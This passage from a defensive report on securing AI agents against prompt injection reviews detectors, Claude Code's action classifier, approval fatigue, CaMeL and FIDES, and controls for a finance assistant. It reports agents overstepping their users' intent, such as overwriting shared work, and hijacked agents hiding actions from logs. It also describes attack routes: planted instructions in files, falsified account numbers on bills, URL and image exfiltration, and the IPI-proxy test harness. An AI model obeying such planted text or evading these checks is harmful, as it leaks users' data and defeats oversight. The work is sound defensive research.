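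Even 100 injected pages in a million may be too high an estimate. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000 in Common Crawl, or eight in a million. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,800 would be real. The rate could be much higher for a user whom an attacker has targeted.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the software does with flagged pages. If it blocks them all, the user loses 13,500 harmless pages to avoid 95 attacks. If it only adds a warning to the model's context, most of the 13,500 tasks should go ahead normally. The software can also send flagged pages to a slower, more accurate model. At the prices in Chen and colleagues' test, rechecking them would cost about $260 to $2,500, while using the large models on all million pages would cost $19,000 to $181,000. But the second check can't catch the five attacks the first one missed.

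Detectors have improved in real products. Anthropic reported that its original safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its later ones cut it to 1.4%.

### Checking actions before they happen

An attacker who gets past the detector still needs the agent to do something harmful, so a check on the agent's outgoing actions doesn't have to detect the planted text.

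In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode uses a second model to approve or block the agent's riskier tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent reads or the agent's explanations. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier sees only an attempt to upload passwords that the user never requested. This prevents the planted text from addressing the classifier directly and a hijacked agent from persuading it to approve a call.

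The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it would block. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, this second stage lowered the rate of wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was, for instance taking a request to tidy up as permission to overwrite shared work.

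An outside test found a much higher miss rate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a study in which researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich gave the agent requests with deliberately unclear limits, such as cleaning up old files, in 128 scenarios. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 that were acceptable (19.8%). Anthropic had also found the classifier weakest on such requests. Some of the misses may be edits inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

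Both sets of results come from a coding agent, and they mostly concern an agent that oversteps without an attacker's influence. A hijacked agent is easier to catch when it does something unrelated to the request than when the attacker changes only a detail, such as the account number on a bill the user has asked the agent to pay.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation that wrote attacks against it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

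### Asking the user

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. The user is the right person to decide, but people stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, but this alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

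The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may take more care when their own files are involved. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention, and the gap of 75 percentage points is so large that the testers' lack of involvement could explain much of it and still leave a substantial difference.

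How often people reject an agent's request for approval seems to depend on what they are shown. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single action. People can compare a plan with what they intended, which is often not possible with a line of code. Browsing assistants may have an advantage, since a request to pay a named shop 140 euros is easier to understand than a command, but the shopper would still need to notice if the name or amount was wrong.

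### Limiting where data can go

OpenAI lets ChatGPT automatically open only web addresses that are already in a public index. This rule doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions, so it holds however persuasive the planted text is. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The cost falls on legitimate pages that the index hasn't recorded, such as a fresh set of search results or a personal booking page.

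The security blog Embrace The Red, whose author had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, reviewed the method in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The review calls it a significant improvement but warns that an agent can still leak small amounts of data through which public addresses it visits. Leaking a long document this way would take many visits, and blocking repeat visits to the same address would make it harder.

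The more ordinary weakness is that developers may not apply the check in every product. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but it was missing from the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, places stricter limits on outgoing requests. Willison (2026) welcomed it because it removes one of his three conditions for data theft, a way to send the data out. OpenAI states that a prompt injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of the answer.

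### Separating control from data

The strictest designs prevent the model that chooses the actions from reading any untrusted text, rather than relying on recognising attacks. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025.

CaMeL builds on an idea of Willison's and uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it.

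To illustrate a plan, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at three.

1. The privileged model writes three instructions: read the channel, extract Bob's address from the messages, and send the text "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. It has not seen any of the messages.
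2. The interpreter reads the channel and stores the messages with a label that marks them as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. One message tells AI assistants to delete the channel's files. This has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan contains no instruction to delete anything.
4. Another message claims that Bob has a new address, which belongs to the attacker. The quarantined model may believe this and return the wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from untrusted messages.
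5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that the developer wrote in advance. If the policy forbids recipients taken from untrusted text, the message isn't sent.

The plan stops the attack in step 3 however the attack is worded. Stopping the attack in step 4 requires the policy, which would also block Bob's real address, because that address would have come from the same channel and carried the same label. The developer must get addresses from a trusted directory, ask the user, or accept the risk.

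Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because its design would block their attacks in most of their chosen scenarios, where the agent can plan every step before reading anything. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it.

The researchers also found that the protection can fail even when every agent follows the rules. In their example, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent correctly handled the database text as data but then included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated that whole request as the user's instruction, so its privileged model read the text planted in the database and added a step that emailed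 the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. The agents then completed fewer tasks, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

### The tasks that separation loses

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), shows the drawback of this approach more clearly. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It puts untrusted text in a sealed variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model opens the variable, the system treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted and refuses consequential actions such as payments.

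Some tasks suit this design well. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner has a quarantined model write the summary and forwards it without reading it. When a task depends on what the emails say, the planner can sometimes work with very little of their content. If the user wants a calendar entry only when one of the emails contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can return just yes or no. An attacker can falsify that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it.

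Other tasks can't work this way. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planner has to read the file, and FIDES then blocks the payment or change of details the instructions call for. Ma and colleagues found that such requests are also the easiest to hijack.

Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column shows how many tasks require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads.

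| Setting | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, FIDES | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks, while FIDES fell for none after the researchers discarded three that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. The attacks were fixed texts, but this matters less than usual because FIDES's policy check doesn't depend on their wording.

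Some of the tasks lost under FIDES were still possible. Only a tenth of the travel tasks required the agent to choose its steps as it read, yet the completion rate fell by 29 percentage points, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, almost as many as the ordinary agent completed with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks, but even a better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

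*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a later comparison of several defences, also found CaMeL the most secure and the least useful. It used newly written attacks, apparently about 40 of them. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with a security company, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The 5-point difference in attack success between CaMeL and PromptArmor would be only two cases out of 40, so the evidence for a gap in security is much weaker than the evidence for a gap in usefulness. The attacks were also not adapted to each defence, which favours defences that rely on recognising attacks.

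These designs are probably less suited to open-ended browsing than to office work. An agent on an unfamiliar site chooses most of its clicks after seeing the page, so it can't write the whole plan beforehand.

### Whether layers fail together

Developers often reply to results like Nasr and colleagues' by pointing out that no product relies on a single defence. Anthropic argues that the protection from its two layers compounds. An attack must first get past the scan of incoming text. It must then make the agent produce an action that a second classifier, which never saw the text, considers safe and in line with the user's request.

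If the two layers fail independently, the gain is large. A scan that misses 5% of attacks and an action check that misses 10% would together miss 0.5%. In general, the chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{scan misses}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{scan missed}).$$

The last term is the chance that the action check fails on attacks that get past the scan, and it may be well above 10%. For example, an attacker might send a genuine-looking bill with the wrong account number. The page contains no suspicious command for the scan to find, and the payment matches what the user asked for, so the attack gets past both layers because it looks genuine. An adaptive attacker will look for such cases. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, noting that an injection that hijacks the agent may then get past the second layer too.

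Its study of approval requests contains some evidence on whether defences fail independently. Auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110, rather than to the roughly 100 expected if the failures had been independent. Both reviewers were judging the same command, so their mistakes may overlap more than those of a page scan and an action check would.

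Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors used together. The detectors overlap because they all look for signs of an attack in the same text.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they work on different principles. For example, a persuasive page doesn't change an index of public addresses or a rule that untrusted text may not choose a payee. But these controls on actions and data don't cover an attack that only falsifies the answer, so the only defences left against it are the model's training and the page detector. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding the detector reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on the answer from 98.00% to 91.29%.

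## What organisations do before sensitive data is involved

No defence in the published tests both stops a determined attacker and leaves the assistant fully useful. Organisations that want to use an assistant on private material therefore also limit what it could reach or do after a successful attack. For example, a finance department might want an assistant that reads supplier contracts and searches the web to check whether a price rise follows the terms of a contract, or whether a supplier is close to insolvency.

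### Whether to go ahead

The strictest official advice might rule out the project. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Most companies would consider supplier contracts sensitive because they contain prices, bank details and staff names.

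The agencies distinguish agents, which act on their own, from models that write text for a person to use. An assistant that reads one contract and answers a question is closer to a model that only writes text, while one that also browses, sends email and pays bills is clearly an agent. The department can follow the advice more closely by keeping the contracts away from agents. It can also consider whether it needs a language model at all, since an ordinary database can list renewal dates.

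In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner said security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. By AI browsers it meant browsers with an AI sidebar and an agent that can carry out transactions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the block was to last until companies could manage the risks adequately. Besides prompt injection, Gartner's analysts worried about expensive mistaken purchases, stolen logins, and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them.

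Such a block is hard to keep up to date. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that Microsoft Edge already met the definition and that Chrome was moving towards it. A company that had blocked only Comet and Atlas by name would now be blocking one browser that no longer works, and staff with an eligible Google plan could still use auto browse in Chrome.

Critics also doubt that a ban can work. Security Boulevard's opinion article *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argued that a ban was futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. If an employer forbids these tools and offers nothing else, some staff will probably turn to personal accounts, where the company has no contract, logs or control over settings, though an opinion article can't establish how many would. The finance department can take account of both positions by blocking agents that work inside employees' logged-in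 browsers and offering an approved assistant without those logins.

### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes two lists of risks with advice on reducing them. It released the latest list for language-model applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026) and a list for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by Invicti, which sells security testing software, the first list covers models that work as one component of an application, and the second covers models that use tools, keep memory and affect other systems. Both lists apply to the finance assistant.

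Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language models, and disclosure of sensitive information is second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP mainly advises organisations to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. In September, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce limits on an agent while it is running.

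The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance on agents. In January, its AI centre, CAISI (2026), asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security. The centre's agent initiative also covers industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' identities, according to ExecutiveGov. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from 9 November, classifies attacks and mitigations. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft would give the finance department and its vendor a shared vocabulary, but NIST intends it as a basis for later practice guides.

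NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". An October document also gives the centre a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so anyone looking for its guidance may need to search for both names.

### Sorting the documents

Before connecting anything, the department decides which documents the assistant may read. It might use these classes:

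| Class | Example | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Company filings, published price lists | Read them and use them in web searches |
| Internal | Blank contract templates | Read them, but keep them out of web searches |
| Confidential | Signed supplier contracts | Read the one that a question concerns, without web access |
| Restricted | Bank details, salaries, legal disputes | Nothing |

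Limiting which classes of file the assistant can read reduces what an attack or a mistake could expose. But one file often belongs to several classes. A signed contract may have bank details on its last page, so the organisation has to remove that page from the assistant's copy or treat the whole file as restricted. Some contracts also have a confidentiality clause that forbids sharing them with other companies, which may include the assistant's vendor.

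The department can't judge from a secrecy label whether to trust the text. Suppliers draft many of these contracts and could hide instructions in them, so a contract can be both confidential and untrusted. Somebody could also sort a file into the wrong class.

### Terms with the vendor

The department then needs an agreement with the vendor on how long it will keep the data, whether it will use the data to train models, and where it will store and process the data. One setting rarely covers all of these. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, for example, describes a strict security setting that doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use conversations for training.

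Contracts that name individuals also come under data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a written agreement that binds the vendor to follow the company's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. If the planned use is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, the company must assess that risk in advance and consult its data-protection authority if it can't reduce the risk enough.

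Business products often have stricter defaults than personal ones. On OpenAI's Enterprise plans, the settings that share developers' inputs and outputs with OpenAI are off by default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Enterprise Guide*. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Enterprise* lists a choice of ten storage regions and encryption with customer-managed keys. Both descriptions come from outside companies, so an organisation should check them against its own agreement with OpenAI. Customer-managed keys let a company make stored copies unreadable by withdrawing the key, but the service still has to decrypt a document before the model can read it.

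These terms reduce the risk that the vendor keeps or reuses the contracts. They do not protect against attackers, and they may not cover search providers or plugin makers, which receive parts of the same requests.

### An account for the assistant

An assistant that works through an employee's login can open everything the employee can. The department instead creates a separate account for the assistant that can read active supplier contracts but can't access email or payments. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with credentials that expire when the job is done.

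In one hypothetical example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses gains all this access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

A shared account can also give staff too much access. If the assistant can read 800 contracts and answers anyone in the department, a trainee who may open only 20 of them could ask about the other 780. The software therefore has to combine the limits. Let $U$ be the documents the user may open, $G$ those the assistant's account may open, and $T$ those the task needs. The assistant should receive only

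$$U \cap G \cap T.$$

For a question about one of the trainee's contracts, that is a single document. The software should also repeat the check for every request. The agencies warn that if it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that should no longer apply.

The account limits how much a hijacked assistant can take, but everything the account can read is still exposed. There is also no settled view on how best to identify agents. NIST began a series of blog posts on the question in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

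### Separating web research from contracts

The most useful decision is probably to set up two assistants, one to read contracts and one to research the web. The contract reader can't browse, send messages or load anything from outside the company. Because it combines untrusted text with private data, Meta's Rule of Two would forbid it to communicate externally without a reliable check. The web researcher can browse, but it has no files, no logged-in sessions and no memory of the contracts.

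Suppose a supplier has announced a 12% price rise:

1. The employee asks the contract reader how prices may change. It answers that they follow the consumer price index, up to 5% a year, and shows the clause.
2. The employee asks the web researcher for the latest annual change in that index, without mentioning the supplier or the contract.
3. The web researcher returns a figure and a link to the statistics office.
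4. The employee checks both sources and sees that the rise breaks the contract.

A malicious web page can't reach the contract in this arrangement, because the assistant that reads the page was never given the contract. The employee can still reveal the secret by asking that assistant how to leave a contract with a named supplier before its 12% price rise. Anyone at the search provider who read that query would learn about the dispute.

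Hidden text in the contract could also make the contract reader misreport the clause. To keep the same text from causing a leak, the chat window has to show links as plain text and block outside images, since loading such images is how data leaked in EchoLeak.

The separation slows work because the employee has to carry information between the two assistants. Software could do this by passing only a number or a date, as some designs that separate control from data do. If it passes whole web pages to the contract reader, it gives strangers another way to influence the answer. The agencies also recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what one can pass to another.

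### What Lockdown Mode changes

Some products have settings that help protect sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules apply regardless of the model's output. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only cached copies of web pages, so a page request doesn't reach the live site and can't send confidential text, such as a contract, to the site's owner. Lockdown Mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or fetching images from the web.

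Users of personal and small-business accounts turn on Lockdown Mode themselves and can turn it off for a single chat. In a company-managed workspace, an administrator assigns it to people through a role, which still applies if another role gives the same person wider access.

In managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI grades the risk by whether the company trusts the app and who can see the result. The finance examples in this table are illustrations.

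| Access | OpenAI's advice | Finance example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Not recommended | A plugin from an unknown developer |
| Writing through a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | Not recommended | A comment on a portal shared with suppliers |
| Writing through a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Use with caution | A note in a folder for finance staff |
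| Reading through a trusted app | Use with caution, lower risk than writing | A contract in the company's file store |

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An administrator who turned the mode on but left Codex available to the same staff would therefore leave open a route to the internet. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* advises companies to decide who needs Codex, and which logging, retention and network controls they require, before they invite most users.

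OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all leaks, and names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The mode also doesn't change memory or file uploads.

### Approved sites and tools

The web researcher probably needs only a few sites, such as the company register, the statistics office, the central bank and some news outlets. A list of approved sites keeps it away from pages that an attacker has set up and promoted in search results. The list also limits where the assistant can send data.

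Such a list controls which sites the assistant visits, but not who wrote the text on them. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that an attacker may be able to plant text in wiki pages, comment fields and other companies' widgets on an approved site. For example, a news site on the finance department's list might have reader comments under an article about a supplier. Even with the list working as intended, the assistant would receive a planted comment along with the article.

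The department can narrow the list to site sections that have no comments, or remove comments before the model receives the page. It would still depend on each site's security and on the companies that supply the site's adverts. A short list can also make answers worse if the only report of a supplier's difficulties is in a local newspaper that isn't on it.

Organisations also need a list of approved tools. The agencies recommend approving particular versions and checking them regularly, because an update can change what a tool does or the description the model is given. This reduces the risk from malicious or careless tool makers, but an approved tool can still pass the model text that a stranger wrote.

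### Approval for payments, exports and access changes

The finance assistant doesn't need a payment tool to read contracts, and leaving the tool out is safer than asking someone to approve each payment. If the department later wants the assistant to prepare payments, ordinary software should compare the recipient's account with the one in the supplier's record. When they differ, an employee can call the supplier on a number the company already has, since the attacker may have written the one on the invoice.

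An export request should show the destination, the files and the number of records. The agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide in advance which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text telling the model that approval wasn't necessary.

SC Media relays similar advice from OWASP to require explicit confirmation before any irreversible action. It also recommends keeping the ability to run functions in ordinary application code, out of the model's direct control.

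Requiring approval reduces the risk of harmful actions that a person can recognise. But attention seems to fade as requests become more frequent, as it did among Anthropic's testers, so a department that asks for approval twice a week will probably get more careful answers than one that asks 50 times a day. Even a careful employee may approve an export that looks routine but includes a contract that should have been left out.

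### Filters and logs

A data-loss filter checks outgoing text for material that shouldn't leave the company, such as bank account numbers, its contract reference codes, or long passages that match a stored contract. The agencies recommend tuning these filters to the way agents behave.

The filter can stop accidents, such as an employee pasting a whole clause into the web researcher. It is weaker against an attacker, who can have the model encode the text before sending it. It can also miss a short paraphrase, such as a sentence about a supplier raising prices in March, which contains no account number or reference code. Stricter rules catch more of these sentences but also block ordinary questions about prices.

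Logs help the department find out what happened when other measures fail. For each request, they should record who asked, which contracts and pages the assistant opened, what each tool did and who approved it. Network logs also matter, because a program other than the assistant can send the web request that leaks the data, as can happen when Slack previews a link.

A hijacked agent might try to hide its actions, so the agencies recommend denying agents permission to write to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. Logs are also another store of sensitive material, since they can contain passages from the contracts as well as the questions. They are useful only if someone reads them, and the agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are large, repetitive and hard to interpret. The department could start with requests that a filter or an employee blocked, which are few and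 more likely to matter.

### Checking the answers

Wrong answers may cause harm more often than hijacking. For its 2026 list, OWASP examined 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Invicti reports that security practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP placed it seventh in the final list, up from ninth.

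For a claim from the web, the employee should open every cited source, find the passage and check its date. Checking a few isn't enough. Suppose a report cites 20 sources and two of them don't support its claims. An employee who opens five at random will miss both bad citations more than half the time:

$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \approx 0.55.$$

When the assistant makes a claim about a contract, it should give the clause and page number, and the employee should check the original file, because the text the model received may differ from what the page shows. For example, a converter may have dropped a footnote. The agencies recommend confirming important points against several sources. This works only if the sources are independent, since three news sites that repeat the same press release count as one source.

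Checking the assistant's claims against its sources catches invented or misread claims, but it can't reveal what the assistant left out. An employee who checks a correct statement about a price cap won't discover a later clause that removes the cap. Before launch, the department can measure omissions by running the assistant on contracts its lawyers have already summarised and comparing the summaries. For decisions about large sums, someone still has to read the full contract.

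### Attack tests before launch

A tester can't easily use standard attack benchmarks on an assistant that may visit only approved sites. Their planted text is on pages that the assistant can't reach, and adding those pages to the list would change the system under test. IPI-proxy, an open-source tool, solves this by altering approved pages on their way to the assistant:

1. The assistant requests a page from an approved site through the proxy, a program that relays its web traffic. The real site returns its normal page.
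2. The proxy checks that the address is part of the test and picks one of 820 attack texts, which Chen, Toyoda and colleagues collected from six published benchmarks.
3. It hides the text in a code comment, hides it with styling, or works it into a plausible paragraph. It then inserts the result at one of six places in the page.
4. The assistant receives the altered page, while the real site stays unchanged.
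5. If the assistant follows an instruction to send data to the tester's server, the server records the request.

The choices give $820 \times 3 \times 6 = 14{,}760$ combinations for a single page, so a tester would normally run only some of them. Changing one choice at a time can show, for example, whether an assistant ignores instructions in code comments but follows those in ordinary paragraphs.

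Chen, Toyoda and colleagues present the tool and the reasoning behind it. They explain how planted text could reach an assistant through an approved site, but they do not measure how often it would succeed. The attack texts are also fixed, so a good result would be weak evidence that the assistant could resist an attacker who adapts. The tester's server detects only data that reaches it, so an attack that falsified the answer would appear to have failed. If the company's network blocked the request to that server, the tester would have to check the network log to learn that the model had obeyed the planted text. The company must also be able to route the assistant's traffic through the proxy, which may not be possible when the vendor runs the browser.

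The finance department should therefore also test attacks that arrive through contracts, by hiding instructions in copies with invented prices and account numbers. It should count the ordinary questions that the assistant still answers correctly, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or a tool. The agencies recommend testing in a sandbox before expanding access in stages. The department might begin with five employees and 50 low-value contracts. Testing reduces the risk from known weaknesses, but passing the tests doesn't rule out others.

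### Cutting off access

The department needs a plan for stopping the assistant before it has a reason to use one. If an employee notices the assistant opening contracts that nobody asked about, the plan could be:

1. Disable the assistant's account in the contract store and end its active sessions. Turning off the chat product alone may leave a connection working.
2. Save the logs before the vendor's normal deletion date.
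3. List the contracts that the assistant opened and treat their contents as exposed.
4. Replace any passwords or keys in those files, and warn the suppliers affected about false invoices.
5. Delete stored memories and scheduled tasks, find the cause, and run the attack tests again before restoring access.

If the exposed contracts contain personal data, EU law normally requires the company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

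Many of these steps also appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include retaining evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but say they may also apply to companies that use such agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a hijacked finance assistant. The department's own plan should cover both a hijacking and an agent's own mistake.

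Short-lived credentials limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, because a stolen credential that expires after 15 minutes soon stops working. A hijacked assistant may still receive a new one for its next task, so the company also has to be able to stop issuing them. Neither measure can recover a contract that has already left the company.

### Whether these measures reduce incidents

There is little evidence that these measures reduce incidents. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and give no incident rates for organisations that follow it. They also acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

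OWASP's incident data are also inconclusive. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP says that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and interprets the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

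The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if victims didn't notice, or if a database recorded an injection under its effect, such as a data leak. Public vulnerability databases mainly describe flaws in software products, so a company whose own assistant followed a planted instruction might have nothing to submit to them. It might also prefer not to publicise the incident.

OWASP based three-quarters of its ranking on a vote by hundreds of practitioners and one-quarter on incidents. Prompt injection's top position therefore mostly reflects what those practitioners consider dangerous. Their judgment is useful, but it doesn't show which controls they use or how well those controls work.

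To measure the effect of a control such as separate accounts, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without it and know how often attackers targeted each one. Comparing incident counts alone could mislead, because companies with many controls may also run more agents and keep better logs, so they could report more incidents even if each agent were safer.

Some measures need less such evidence. If the contract reader has no way to send data out, planted text can't make it do so, and the department can confirm this by checking its permissions and network connections. Approval requests and data-loss filters depend on a person or program recognising something harmful, so the department can't know how much they help without measuring how often they fail.
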